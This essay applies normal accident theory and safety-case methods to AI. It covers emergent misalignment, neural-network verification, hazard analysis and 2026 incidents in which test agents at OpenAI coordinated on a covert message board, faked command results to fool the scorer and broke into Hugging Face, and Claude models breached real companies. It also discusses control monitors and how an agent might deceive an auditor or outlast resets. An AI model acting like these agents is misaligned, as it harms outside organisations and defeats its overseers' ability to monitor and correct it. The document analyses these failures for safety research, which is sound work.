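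The dispute has narrowed but not quite ended. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites a review of around 100 papers, most of which still equated emergence with sudden appearance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Wei's definition depends on comparison with small models, so the same abilities would not have looked emergent if people had built only large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested and shows smooth curves in the underlying probabilities.

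Schaeffer's point is a good one, but it gives hazard analysts only limited reassurance. A smooth curve helps someone who has already identified the ability and chosen a measure for it, and the 137 abilities were listed because people had already found them. The jump is also real for users, since a drug dose with one wrong digit is a wrong dose. Rao and colleagues add that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure, so nobody can track malice the way they can track arithmetic by counting correct digits.

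### What a copy makes possible

A network is easier to test than a reactor because its owner can copy it. Researchers can run a thousand copies at once, restart each from exactly the same state, and try something dangerous on one before deleting it. They can also read every weight and every intermediate result. Betley's team found out what their model would do by asking it questions, without needing an accident.

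Copies of a model make it easy to repeat a test, but somebody still has to choose the questions. Finding no malicious answers among 100 answers to each of eight questions suggests, by the 3/n rule, a rate below about 0.4%, but only for those eight questions, which did not include Dubiński's fishing trip. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 170 use fixed prompts to check for risks that somebody had already defined. Only two look for risks that nobody had thought of.

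Inspection can reveal what such tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Dubiński's group found that a model trained on data containing 5% insecure code gave malicious answers if asked to write them as Python strings. The two results came from different experiments, but they suggest that a model's internals can contain warning signs that standard questions don't bring out. Wang and colleagues admit that theirs was an easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

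It would be more useful to predict a change before training causes it. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to account for 20% to 50% of the variation in its scores across questions after fine-tuning. But they fitted that relationship to scores from a model they had already fine-tuned, so it can't be used to predict whether a new dataset will cause trouble. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses the harder task of predicting changes in advance, with over 5,000 questions about what would happen to 17 models after training on 32 datasets. Leading language models were not naturally good at answering them. When researchers edited training data based on the forecasts, models often did better on multiple-choice tests, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved.

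### Proofs about networks

Engineers can sometimes prove a bound on a network, as they can for a cellular automaton. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3:

h = max(0, 2a − b), output = 3 − 2h

The smallest possible h is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the output always lies between 0.8 and 2. If a negative output were the hazard, these bounds would rule it out for every input in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

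Tracking only the range of each number becomes less accurate with more layers. If a later layer calculates h − h, the answer is always zero, but this method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up until the bound is too loose to be useful. Exact methods avoid them by treating the cases where each unit is zero and where it isn't separately. For 300 units that could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good programs can skip most of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of networks of about that size, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only modest properties, such as that no tiny change to one particular photograph will alter its label.

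No comparable proof exists for the broad behaviour of a large language model. One reason is that there are too many possible prompts to check. With 50,000 possible words or word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of length 20. The other reason is that a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and nobody has a formula for "malicious advice", a problem that even infinitely fast computers would not solve. Engineers can instead prove things about the ordinary software around a model, such as that the software contains no command to open a valve.

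### Which kind of surprise

Emergent misalignment is a poor example of a system accident, because nothing failed in Betley's experiment. The training program reduced the error score as its designers intended, on data that the researchers had chosen. A single cause was enough to produce the misalignment. The process also had plenty of slack, since a developer can stop training and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

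Conditional misalignment comes closer to what Perrow had in mind. It arises from a combination of some bad examples in the training data, enough good ones that tests find no problem, and a cue in a user's question. Each is harmless enough alone, and the good examples conceal the fault, much as the indicator light did at Three Mile Island. This somewhat supports the claim that there are too many combinations to check. But the known triggers are simple, such as a mention of fish, and somebody who had read the training data might guess them. Guessing triggers from the data used in a large model's original training would be much harder.

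Trained networks lend more support to the claim that systems are too opaque to understand. An analyst can see every weight in a network and still not know what any of them does, which leaves her worse off than a refinery's engineers. But she has months to study the network, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, and tools such as Wang's have already made some of its internal workings understandable.

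Trained networks add the least to the argument from unpredictability in principle, although they may look like the best example of it. As far as anyone knows, the only way to get a model's exact answer is to run the model, which makes the answer weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and rough shortcuts such as Li's and Zhang's already predict part of the pattern. Running the model is also easy. Predicting the result of a training run is harder, but a developer can train the model and examine it before anyone else uses it.

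The experiment fits Downer's idea of an epistemic accident better than any of these. It upset the belief, described by Domingues and colleagues, that training a model on a narrow task should change how it does that task and little else. The surprise also has the features Downer lists, since it recurs in other models, upsets theory and has taught researchers a lot. However, the belief had been tested less than Boeing's confidence in the 737, and a 2023 study had already found that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. The evidence therefore supports a milder version of Downer's claim, in which people rely on beliefs about training that they have barely tested. Those beliefs are still uncertain, since researchers who repeat the experiment disagree about whether larger models are more at risk.

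## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 fit normal accident theory?

A developer who distrusts a single model can test a copy and delete it, but that becomes harder once people connect many models to tools and networks and leave them running. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or opening web pages, until it finishes a task. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Later that month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three smaller break-ins by its models.

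### An older prediction

Williams and Yampolskiy had already applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). They argued that giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder for operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more common.

One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples, called bursting, is older than today's neural networks. An adaptive controller estimates how a plant behaves and adjusts itself to suit. If the plant runs smoothly for a long time, its signals carry too little information to keep the estimates accurate, and they drift until the controller suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillations supply the missing information, so the estimates recover and the plant settles down. Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers had no way of predicting bursting, because it happens only when the controller is running a real plant.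 That seems too strong, since anyone who understood how the estimates worked could have asked how a long quiet period would affect them.

They also thought AI could do harm only through power that people gave it directly. This was reasonable in 2021, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet.

Groups of agents can also be tightly coupled in a way that no diagram shows. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios for an electricity grid in which trading agents follow one another, keep prices high without agreeing to, or develop their own ways of communicating. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 homes each have an agent that charges the car when electricity is cheap. If the agents are copies of one model reading the same price, they may all start charging in the same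 minute and draw seven megawatts at once, although they aren't connected to each other. This is the common-cause problem again. These hypothetical scenarios show what could happen, but not how often.

### Two months at OpenAI

The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they all got their software from one shared internal service.

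Two staff members of METR, which investigates the behaviour of AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the shared service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

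The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had worked out the answers within hours, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got them, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the agents took a long series of steps based on a mistaken belief about a process they couldn't see.

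The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| Late May | Several used the board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
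| 4–7 July | They overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | They set up a new board | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | They took control of some of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and realised that its agents were probably the attackers |

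### Failures that agents went looking for

Perrow's theory requires several small failures that interact, and there were many here. The shared service and Hugging Face's systems had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had programs that monitor models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. Strangers had exposed their own credentials, and staff had let the run continue in June.

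OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to three conditions: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. Each condition made the next more likely, so the combination was less rare than OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected confluence of events" suggests. An impossible task keeps a persistent agent searching, and the longer an agent searched, the more likely it was to find the board and the requests posted there. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The risk of impossible tasks was also known, because the test's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs might be impossible to exploit in the intended way.

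The agents also differed from anything in Perrow's examples because they searched for weaknesses. At a chemical plant, three valves have to stick at the same time by chance. Suppose that a break-in needs three weaknesses, and that any one attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting on each. If all three had to turn up in the same attempt, it would take on average

1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000 attempts

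If an agent can find one, write it down and go on to the next, it takes about

1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 attempts

The message board let one agent continue from where another had stopped. Fault trees that treat failures as chance events will therefore badly underestimate the probability of this kind of accident. Security engineers have always had to plan for intruders who search for weaknesses, but here the systems under test were doing the searching.

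The agents also interfered with the evidence people would use to understand them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had replaced the results of some commands with false ones. All the cases they found were small trials, meant to deceive the scoring program and not people. OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% finding unless OpenAI means that no agent changed a record already in the log. At Three Mile Island, a badly designed indicator light misled the operators. An agent that can alter its own record poses a harder problem, because a better instrument may not stay accurate.

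### What people had foreseen

OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might escape. It had designed the sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled connections to outside networks, and tested it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Someone who accepts Leveson's view could argue that OpenAI knew about the hazard and failed to enforce the constraint, so Perrow's theory isn't needed to explain the incident.

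Even so, one of the three investigators, who studies such risks for a living, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That reaction seems compatible with the hazard being known, since people can expect an escape without expecting hundreds of agents to organise one together.

OpenAI trains some models to work in teams through an official tool. It now thinks the habit of improvising other channels began there, and that rewards during training then strengthened it. Erasing the board in early July therefore removed the messages but not the tendency to write them, and a new board appeared within about a day of the tests restarting. The best evidence for Perrow's side is that the training runs and the security tests affected each other through the model's weights, a route that no network diagram shows. Darius and colleagues had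 listed unplanned communication among agents as a risk the previous December, but in the context of an electricity grid.

The case against Perrow is that the agents had already done much of this where people could see it. The internal team that noticed the message board in late May saw the equipment and the first half of the sequence about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in an unrelated run had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials on 26 May without doing much harm, much as the valve at Davis-Besse had stuck while the reactor was at low power. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and adds that the leaders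 who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

This looks like what Turner called a failure of foresight, but OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff were handling. If the June alert was one of hundreds that seemed just as serious, Perrow's defence of Karrasch would apply to the staff who let the run continue. OpenAI is also the only source on who knew what, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored.

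Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which people gradually depart from written procedure until an emergency exposes the gap. Something like the opposite may have happened at OpenAI. The controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat when it chose them, but the models then became more capable.

### Time to step in

The attack moved too fast for a committee to keep up. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. On the morning of 11 July, when one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, about a fifth of the agents then on the board were taking part. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90% of 533 agents soon joined. Messages from other agents could also lead a hesitant agent to continue. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack an outside company,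 then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

People can switch off an agent in a test run at any moment, though, and lose only a test result, whereas nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut a reactor down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators never learned why, but the attack faded and nothing else broke. The agents were tightly coupled to one another, but people had enough slack to intervene, since two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in.

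Perrow's chart gives each system a single degree of coupling, so it has no place for a system like this. The Berkeley researchers would probably find the problem familiar. OpenAI had a safe option that anyone could understand, like a deckhand's power to halt flying on an aircraft carrier, but the staff who got the alert decided they didn't need to use it.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company now knows what to look for. It also says it had already been monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it had the means to monitor these tests but didn't.

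### A wrong setting at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, places the cases between April and July 2026.

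Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, says that a configuration error had left the internet available, and that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, not a deliberate attempt by the models to escape. The incident fits Perrow's definition of a component failure accident much better than the attack on Hugging Face does. Anyone who knew the connection was open could have predicted that a model told to attack a target might attack a real one. The accident did not require a hidden combination of failures, and the remedy is to check the setting.

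The misunderstanding resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where a requirement in one specification was left out of another. If each party had set up what it thought the other wanted, checking each one's equipment separately might have found nothing wrong.

The models' behaviour was less predictable than the open connection. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. An analyst could have listed "internet left on" as a failure and still not known its effect, because that depended on which model was running.

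Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the break-ins before the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. If those three were the only ones, a random check of 10,000 runs would have had about a one-in-five chance of including any of them:

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 19%

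## Arguing that an AI system is safe when its hazards cannot all be listed

Suppose a regulator had asked OpenAI for a safety case before the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The company could have listed the hazard of an agent escaping from its sandbox, but it would probably not have listed hundreds of agents organising an attack together. To argue that the tests were safe, it would therefore also have needed a claim about the hazards missing from its list. Such a claim can take at least three forms:

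| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We have found all the hazards" | Proof that nothing is missing from the list |
| "We have found all the hazards that this method finds" | A record of competent people applying the whole method to an accurate description of the system |
| "We will detect and contain any hazard missing from our list in time" | Tests of detection, limits on how fast harm can spread, and staff who can and will stop the system |

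In 1978 the Lewis committee concluded that nobody can prove a list of accident routes for a large nuclear plant is complete, which rules out arguing that a plant is safe because every hazard has been identified. AI developers are in a worse position than reactor operators, since a trained network has no parts list from which to start identifying hazards.

### STPA on an AI research agent

AI companies write safety frameworks to explain how they will manage severe risks. These mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasts as ways to find hazards. Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that none of the frameworks describes a systematic method. The paper tries out STPA, Leveson's method of searching for unsafe commands.

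His example is an imaginary AI company whose researchers use an agent to write code and run experiments. The agent can read and change confidential code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it would try to cause harm. Tomek Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement based on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should work even against an agent trying to defeat them. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent each rate how suspicious the agent's work looks, and a human auditor inspects the suspicious cases.

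Mylius lists six losses and pursues one, the loss of the company's confidential research. He assumes that somebody has already identified 18 hazards, prints four, and again pursues one, the agent sending confidential data out of the company. He then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom. The commands he numbers run to at least 24, so asking STPA's four questions about each makes roughly 100 questions. For four of the unsafe commands he works out how they might come about:

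- The security team detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down, because managers want the research finished and the team has no authority to overrule them.
- A reset that should clear the agent's memory between tasks doesn't work, and nobody checks.
- The agent persuades the auditor to trust work that he would otherwise have rejected.
- The agent keeps notes in files that it is allowed to change, and so remembers earlier tasks despite the resets.

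Mylius argues that a safety case would be stronger if it addressed the causes the analysis made explicit. He acknowledges that Korbak's sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that another systematic method might have found the same things.

Two of the scenarios resemble what happened at OpenAI ten months later, when staff let a run continue after a security alert and agents left notes for one another on a service meant for something else. This is only mildly encouraging for the method, because resemblances are easy to find afterwards. The diagram would also have been a problem, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and an analyst who drew the intended design would have put no arrow between agents.

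Mylius acknowledges that his analysis needs an accurate diagram and a good initial list of hazards, leaves out everything before deployment, and describes no real company. He recommends that a developer assign one or two people to try STPA on a real system and compare the results with the hazards it already knows about. Google did something similar for the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made with hindsight.

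He also shows how to turn the analysis into a safety case. The system is safe if the company prevents every loss, and the company prevents a loss by preventing every hazard that leads to it. The same reasoning continues down to the scenarios and the evidence against each. He thinks this can build confidence that the case includes every cause. But every step relies on a complete list. The list of ways a command can be unsafe is nearly complete, because a command is either given or not, and if given it is either right or wrong in content, timing or duration. No similar logic shows that the lists of hazards and scenarios are complete. STPA therefore supports the claim to have found all the hazards that the method finds, which is useful but doesn't cover hazards the method misses.

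### Arguing from a continuing search

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that it is infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system before it operates, because people discover new abilities and risks only by testing it in realistic conditions. A supplier may also change a model without telling the people who have built products on it. The paper proposes a pattern called discovery-driven evaluation, which combines three arguments.

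In an invented example, a company claims that its chatbot is safe for answering customers' questions about their bills as long as it has no connection to the payment system.

1. The company argues from design that the chatbot can't move money, whatever it says, because it has no way to reach the payment system.
2. When testers find a problem, such as the chatbot revealing its confidential instructions, engineers work out the cause, fix it, and argue that the fix removes the cause.
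3. The company tests again and estimates the remaining risk. If 3,000 test conversations produce no leak, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about one in 1,000, for conversations like those.

The company keeps searching and revises the case whenever it finds something. Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift "from completeness to adaptability".

Only the argument from design covers hazards that nobody has found. Engineers can explain and fix only the problems they know about, and a test for leaked instructions won't reveal a fault that the testers weren't checking for. Lee and colleagues also ask for evidence of "completeness of evaluation coverage", but testers can show that they covered every situation only if somebody can list the situations.

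A company could at least estimate how good its search is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could search for hazards separately in the same way. Suppose one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, the total is

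15 / 0.6 = 25

The overlap between two teams' searches can be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. If one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. This works only if the teams search independently and all hazards are about equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to find the same obvious hazards. If 14 of their hazards overlapped, the estimated total would be about 21.4 against 21 found, and the search would look almost finished because both teams had missed the same hazards.

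### What developers have promised to look for

Developers' frameworks commit them to very little open-ended searching for hazards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0% for something the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic had the highest weighted average, 34%, and the median company had 18%.

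Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and none scored more than 10%. Amazon and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, hint that their testing might turn up new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks". Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on watching for new risks after release, but nine companies scored 10% or less. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to add new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

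These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Anthropic published research on open-ended testing in 2022, for example, but a company earns credit only for commitments in its framework. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which may give companies a reason to promise less than they actually do. Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework. They also finished scoring before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Still, a regulator who has only the frameworks can't conclude that anyone is looking for unlisted hazards.

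A hazard can also be missing from the list because a company foresaw it but decided to leave it out. Cohere, for example, excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously because it considers research into the likelihood of such harm immature.

### Safe because nobody found a problem

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the same complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, writing from the field that invented safety cases. They find that most published safety cases for advanced AI justify releasing a finished model by arguing that its developers looked for dangerous behaviour and couldn't find any. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that flight tests are only one step in showing it. They want developers to begin the case before training, remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepts the remaining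 risk. A hazard log, a running list of each hazard and what people are doing about it, would help. They warn that without all this, a safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

They also complain that researchers define hazards inconsistently, and ask whether a wrong goal that a model learns in training is always a hazard or only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

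Their comparison with aircraft suits the software around a model better than the model itself. Engineers understand why a particular blade shape resists cracking, but nobody can yet trace most of a network's behaviour back to decisions about its training. Betley's team made a careful, narrow change to a model's training, and the model unexpectedly gave advice about poisoned muffins. Careful decisions still help, but they don't yet justify as much confidence in AI as they do in aircraft.

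The British rule that Feakins and colleagues recommend for remaining risk is also less help than they suggest. It requires a company to reduce a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that a risk assessment seems to break down if a model could cause human extinction, because any chance multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so the company could never stop reducing the risk.

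The worked example examines two dangers to argue that a system will not cause a catastrophe: a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. These two are illustrative, but a full case in the same form would still need a claim about all other dangers.

### Can an AI developer be a high-reliability organisation?

A developer that cannot show its list of hazards is complete can still argue that it will notice trouble early and stop it. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew this lesson from the Berkeley studies of high-reliability organisations. He argued that in risky uses the people and the AI system should together work as such an organisation. The AI should watch itself, its surroundings and the human team for anything odd, and it should have the power to halt operations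 if the team becomes complacent or overconfident. He also argued that people should not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable.

Dietterich's example is face recognition. At 15 public events in South Wales, police used software that correctly picked out 234 people wanted for arrest but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought the police could cope with this if people checked every alarm, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software could not cope with so many errors when facing somebody he believes is armed.

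An AI developer can apply the same test. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, its staff would have had about 1,410 false alarms to check alongside three real break-ins. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take one person about 700 hours, or four months, which a large company can easily afford. But staff could not check every alarm in time if thousands of customers were waiting for answers.

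Dietterich doesn't discuss whether AI meets the conditions that made the Berkeley group's organisations safe. Carrier crews worked with technology that changed slowly, they could usually see trouble coming, and they had time to act.

AI developers don't work with a stable technology, because each new model can behave differently from the last. They can run a model thousands of times a day, which gives them more practice with one version than any aircraft carrier crew gets with one plane, but some of that experience doesn't apply to the next model.

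Some warning signs in 2026 were visible, like the message board at OpenAI, and others were hidden, as when agents there faked the results of commands. A monitor built from a copy of the agent would protect poorly against such behaviour, since the two may share the same flaws or even cooperate. Dietterich recommended combining diverse models for a similar reason, so that one model's error would be less likely to matter.

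OpenAI's staff also had time to act after the June alert, but they let the run continue.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that disasters such as Three Mile Island come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. It argues that people knew about the hazards but that money, politics and organisational habits kept them from acting. (AUC is a score for how accurately a model sorts things into two groups.) Elsewhere the paper draws on Perrow to argue that safe components don't make a safe system, and says that designers would probably have removed a failure if they had foreseen it. These positions are hard to reconcile, but both count against a safety case that rests only on tests of the model. Such a case would leave out the managers, the schedule and the other software, which is where most of the trouble at OpenAI began.

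They doubt that a company can install a safety culture as if it were software. They describe AI companies as having a permanent rush culture, with rapid releases and talk of a race. Appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality. They say the organisation needs to agree in advance that a concern will be decisive, so that it doesn't reopen the argument each time.

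### Planted problems and a deadline

Staff can test detection before they need it. In Mylius's example, an evaluator regularly plants imitation attacks to check that the monitors and the auditor catch them. This is fault injection applied to the safeguards, and it measures what Arlat's group called coverage. If staff plant 300 attacks and the safeguards catch every one, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of similar attacks they would miss.

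To learn about unlisted hazards, staff should imitate symptoms rather than known attacks, as chaos engineers do. They could open an unexplained connection to an outside address, create a file that nobody on the project recognises, or switch off a monitor and time how long it takes somebody to notice. They could also leave a harmless marker in an agent's memory and check that a reset removes it.

Experimenting on agents is riskier than experimenting on Netflix's servers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so an experiment needs a barrier that the agents cannot influence, such as running them on machines with no physical connection to other systems.

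A drill that plants a problem needs to test whether staff act on it as well as whether they catch it. To contain a hazard, they must detect it, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm occurs. At OpenAI the decision was the weak step, so the company would have scored well on a drill that measured only detection. A more useful drill would raise an ambiguous alert, without telling staff that it is a drill, and record whether they stop the run. Stelling and colleagues report that Nvidia promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, but they can't tell from a framework whether the drills take place.

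Even excellent drills would not justify a promise to catch every hazard missing from the list in time, because some harms give no sign before they occur. A defensible claim has to name the route the harm would take. For example, a company might say, "No agent in this test can affect anything outside these machines unless the network block fails, and if it fails we will cut the power within ten minutes." The evidence would be the design of the block, attempts by outsiders to get through it, and records of drills that finished within ten minutes. Like the thermal fuse on the heated tank, the block works against plans that nobody has imagined, as long as they need the network. It would do nothing about a flaw that an agent hides in code that a researcher then copies into a product.
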